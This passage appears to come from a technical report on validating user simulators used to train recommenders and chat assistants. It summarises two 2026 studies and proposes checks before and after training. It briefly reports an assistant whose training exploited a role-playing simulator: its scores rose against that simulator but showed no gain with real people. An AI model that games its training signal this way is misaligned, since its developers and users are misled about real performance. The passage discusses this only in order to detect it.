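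Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, asked whether simulators reproduce the whole range of human behaviour. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the clusters, on a scale where zero means no difference:

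| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The value of a path-specific objective depends on which users return and which leave, so the range of behaviour among simulated users matters. As a simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reproduced the terse, businesslike users in the coding conversations and generated too many enthusiastic, grateful ones. A simulator without impatient users may leave out the people a promotion would drive away.

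A user model that imitates real users well on one kind of task may not do so on another. UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations. It scored only 62.0 on τ-bench, where it sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

For a developer who plans to train a system, the most relevant experiment is Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning, or further training, on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Language models scored the conversations out of 100, and 283 people compared the assistants on writing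 tasks:

| Tested with | Assistant trained with the role-playing model | Assistant trained with the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | +20.0 points | +20.2 points |
| Fine-tuned model | +12.0 points | +21.6 points |
| A second fine-tuned model, not used in training | +11.9 points | +21.7 points |
| Real people | Won 51% of comparisons | Won 58% of comparisons |

The points are gains over the original assistant, which was also the baseline in the human comparisons. Training with the role-playing model produced a large improvement when the assistant was tested with that model, a smaller one with the fine-tuned simulators, and none that people could detect. Much of the gain therefore came from adapting to one simulator's behavior. The second fine-tuned simulator was a better guide to the human result than the training score, and it cost far less than a study with 283 people.

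Using a larger language model improved the fine-tuned simulator but did not make the role-playing one significantly more useful for training. The gap between assistants also widened as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer. Suh and colleagues compare this to how small errors accumulate when a system moves away from the situations it was trained on. Their conversations had at most five exchanges, so a month of simulated visits would give errors far more time to build up.

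All these studies test factual behaviour, meaning what people do in their actual situation, and none tests what the same people would have preferred after a different month of recommendations. A simulator could reproduce every message that people send and still be wrong about how their tastes change, or about who would return under both feeds. It could also produce messages that are far too polite and still predict interests well. The results give developers good reason to test a simulator before relying on it, but they do not prove that simulated preferences are wrong.

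### Checks before and after training

The easiest check is to compare the model's forecasts with held-out choices. A developer should hold out whole users and forecast several weeks at once, for the reasons given above, and report errors separately for different groups of users. A model that fails this check is not worth testing further, but one that passes may still be badly wrong, since the models with r at 0.5 and 0.8 would both pass.

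Next, the developer can test whether the model predicts the results for a randomised trial group that was left out of training. The best group to leave out is the one that saw the baseline feed, because the objective depends on preferences under that feed. The predictions should cover survey answers as well as clicks, and the survey has to include people who stay away from the feed. In the running example, 44% of all users like the topic under the default. A model with r = 0.5 would predict 62%, and a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen users would easily reveal the difference.

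This check detects past influence only if the people in the trial are free of it. If the developer surveyed users who had spent a year with the earlier recommender, about 62% might actually like the topic, and the wrong model would pass the check. The baseline group should consist of new users or people who have been on the baseline feed since they joined.

The developer should then compare several rival user models that have passed both checks. If they give different signs for the effect, the developer can find out which assumption is responsible and try to measure it. Matching results are less informative if the models share mistakes. Mehri and colleagues found that many language-model simulators behave alike, especially those from the same family. Mixing two simulators that behaved differently often brought the results closer to real users, while mixing two similar ones did not help. Zhou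 and colleagues add that agreement between simulators cannot replace a test with people if the claim is about real users.

Each rival model also needs a range of couplings, since none of the earlier checks can determine p. In the running example, with q at 0.8 and independent noise terms, the effect would be:

| Liking rate of users who stay away (r) | p = 0 | p = 0.24 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
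| 0.2 (correct) | −0.20 | −0.056 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | +0.052 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The model in the last row gives the same answer for every p only because it wrongly assumes that visits do not change tastes. If a developer varied p in this model alone, the coupling would appear not to matter. A narrow range of answers is therefore reassuring only if the surveys support the model that produced it.

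Finally, the developer has to repeat the tests after training the recommender. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the system's behaviour, and a model that was accurate for the old feed may be wrong about the new one. The developer should first test the trained recommender on simulators that it did not train with. If its advantage shrinks sharply, as it did for the assistant trained with the role-playing model, the developer should suspect that training exploited the simulator. The developer can then check the predicted return rates, clicks and survey answers in a small randomised trial with real users.

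If the predictions fail, Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the system changes, accounting for its uncertainty, or starting short simulations from real conversations so that errors have less time to build up. Retraining has a drawback for path-specific objectives because the new logs come from people the new recommender has already influenced. The developer therefore needs to set up the baseline group before launch.
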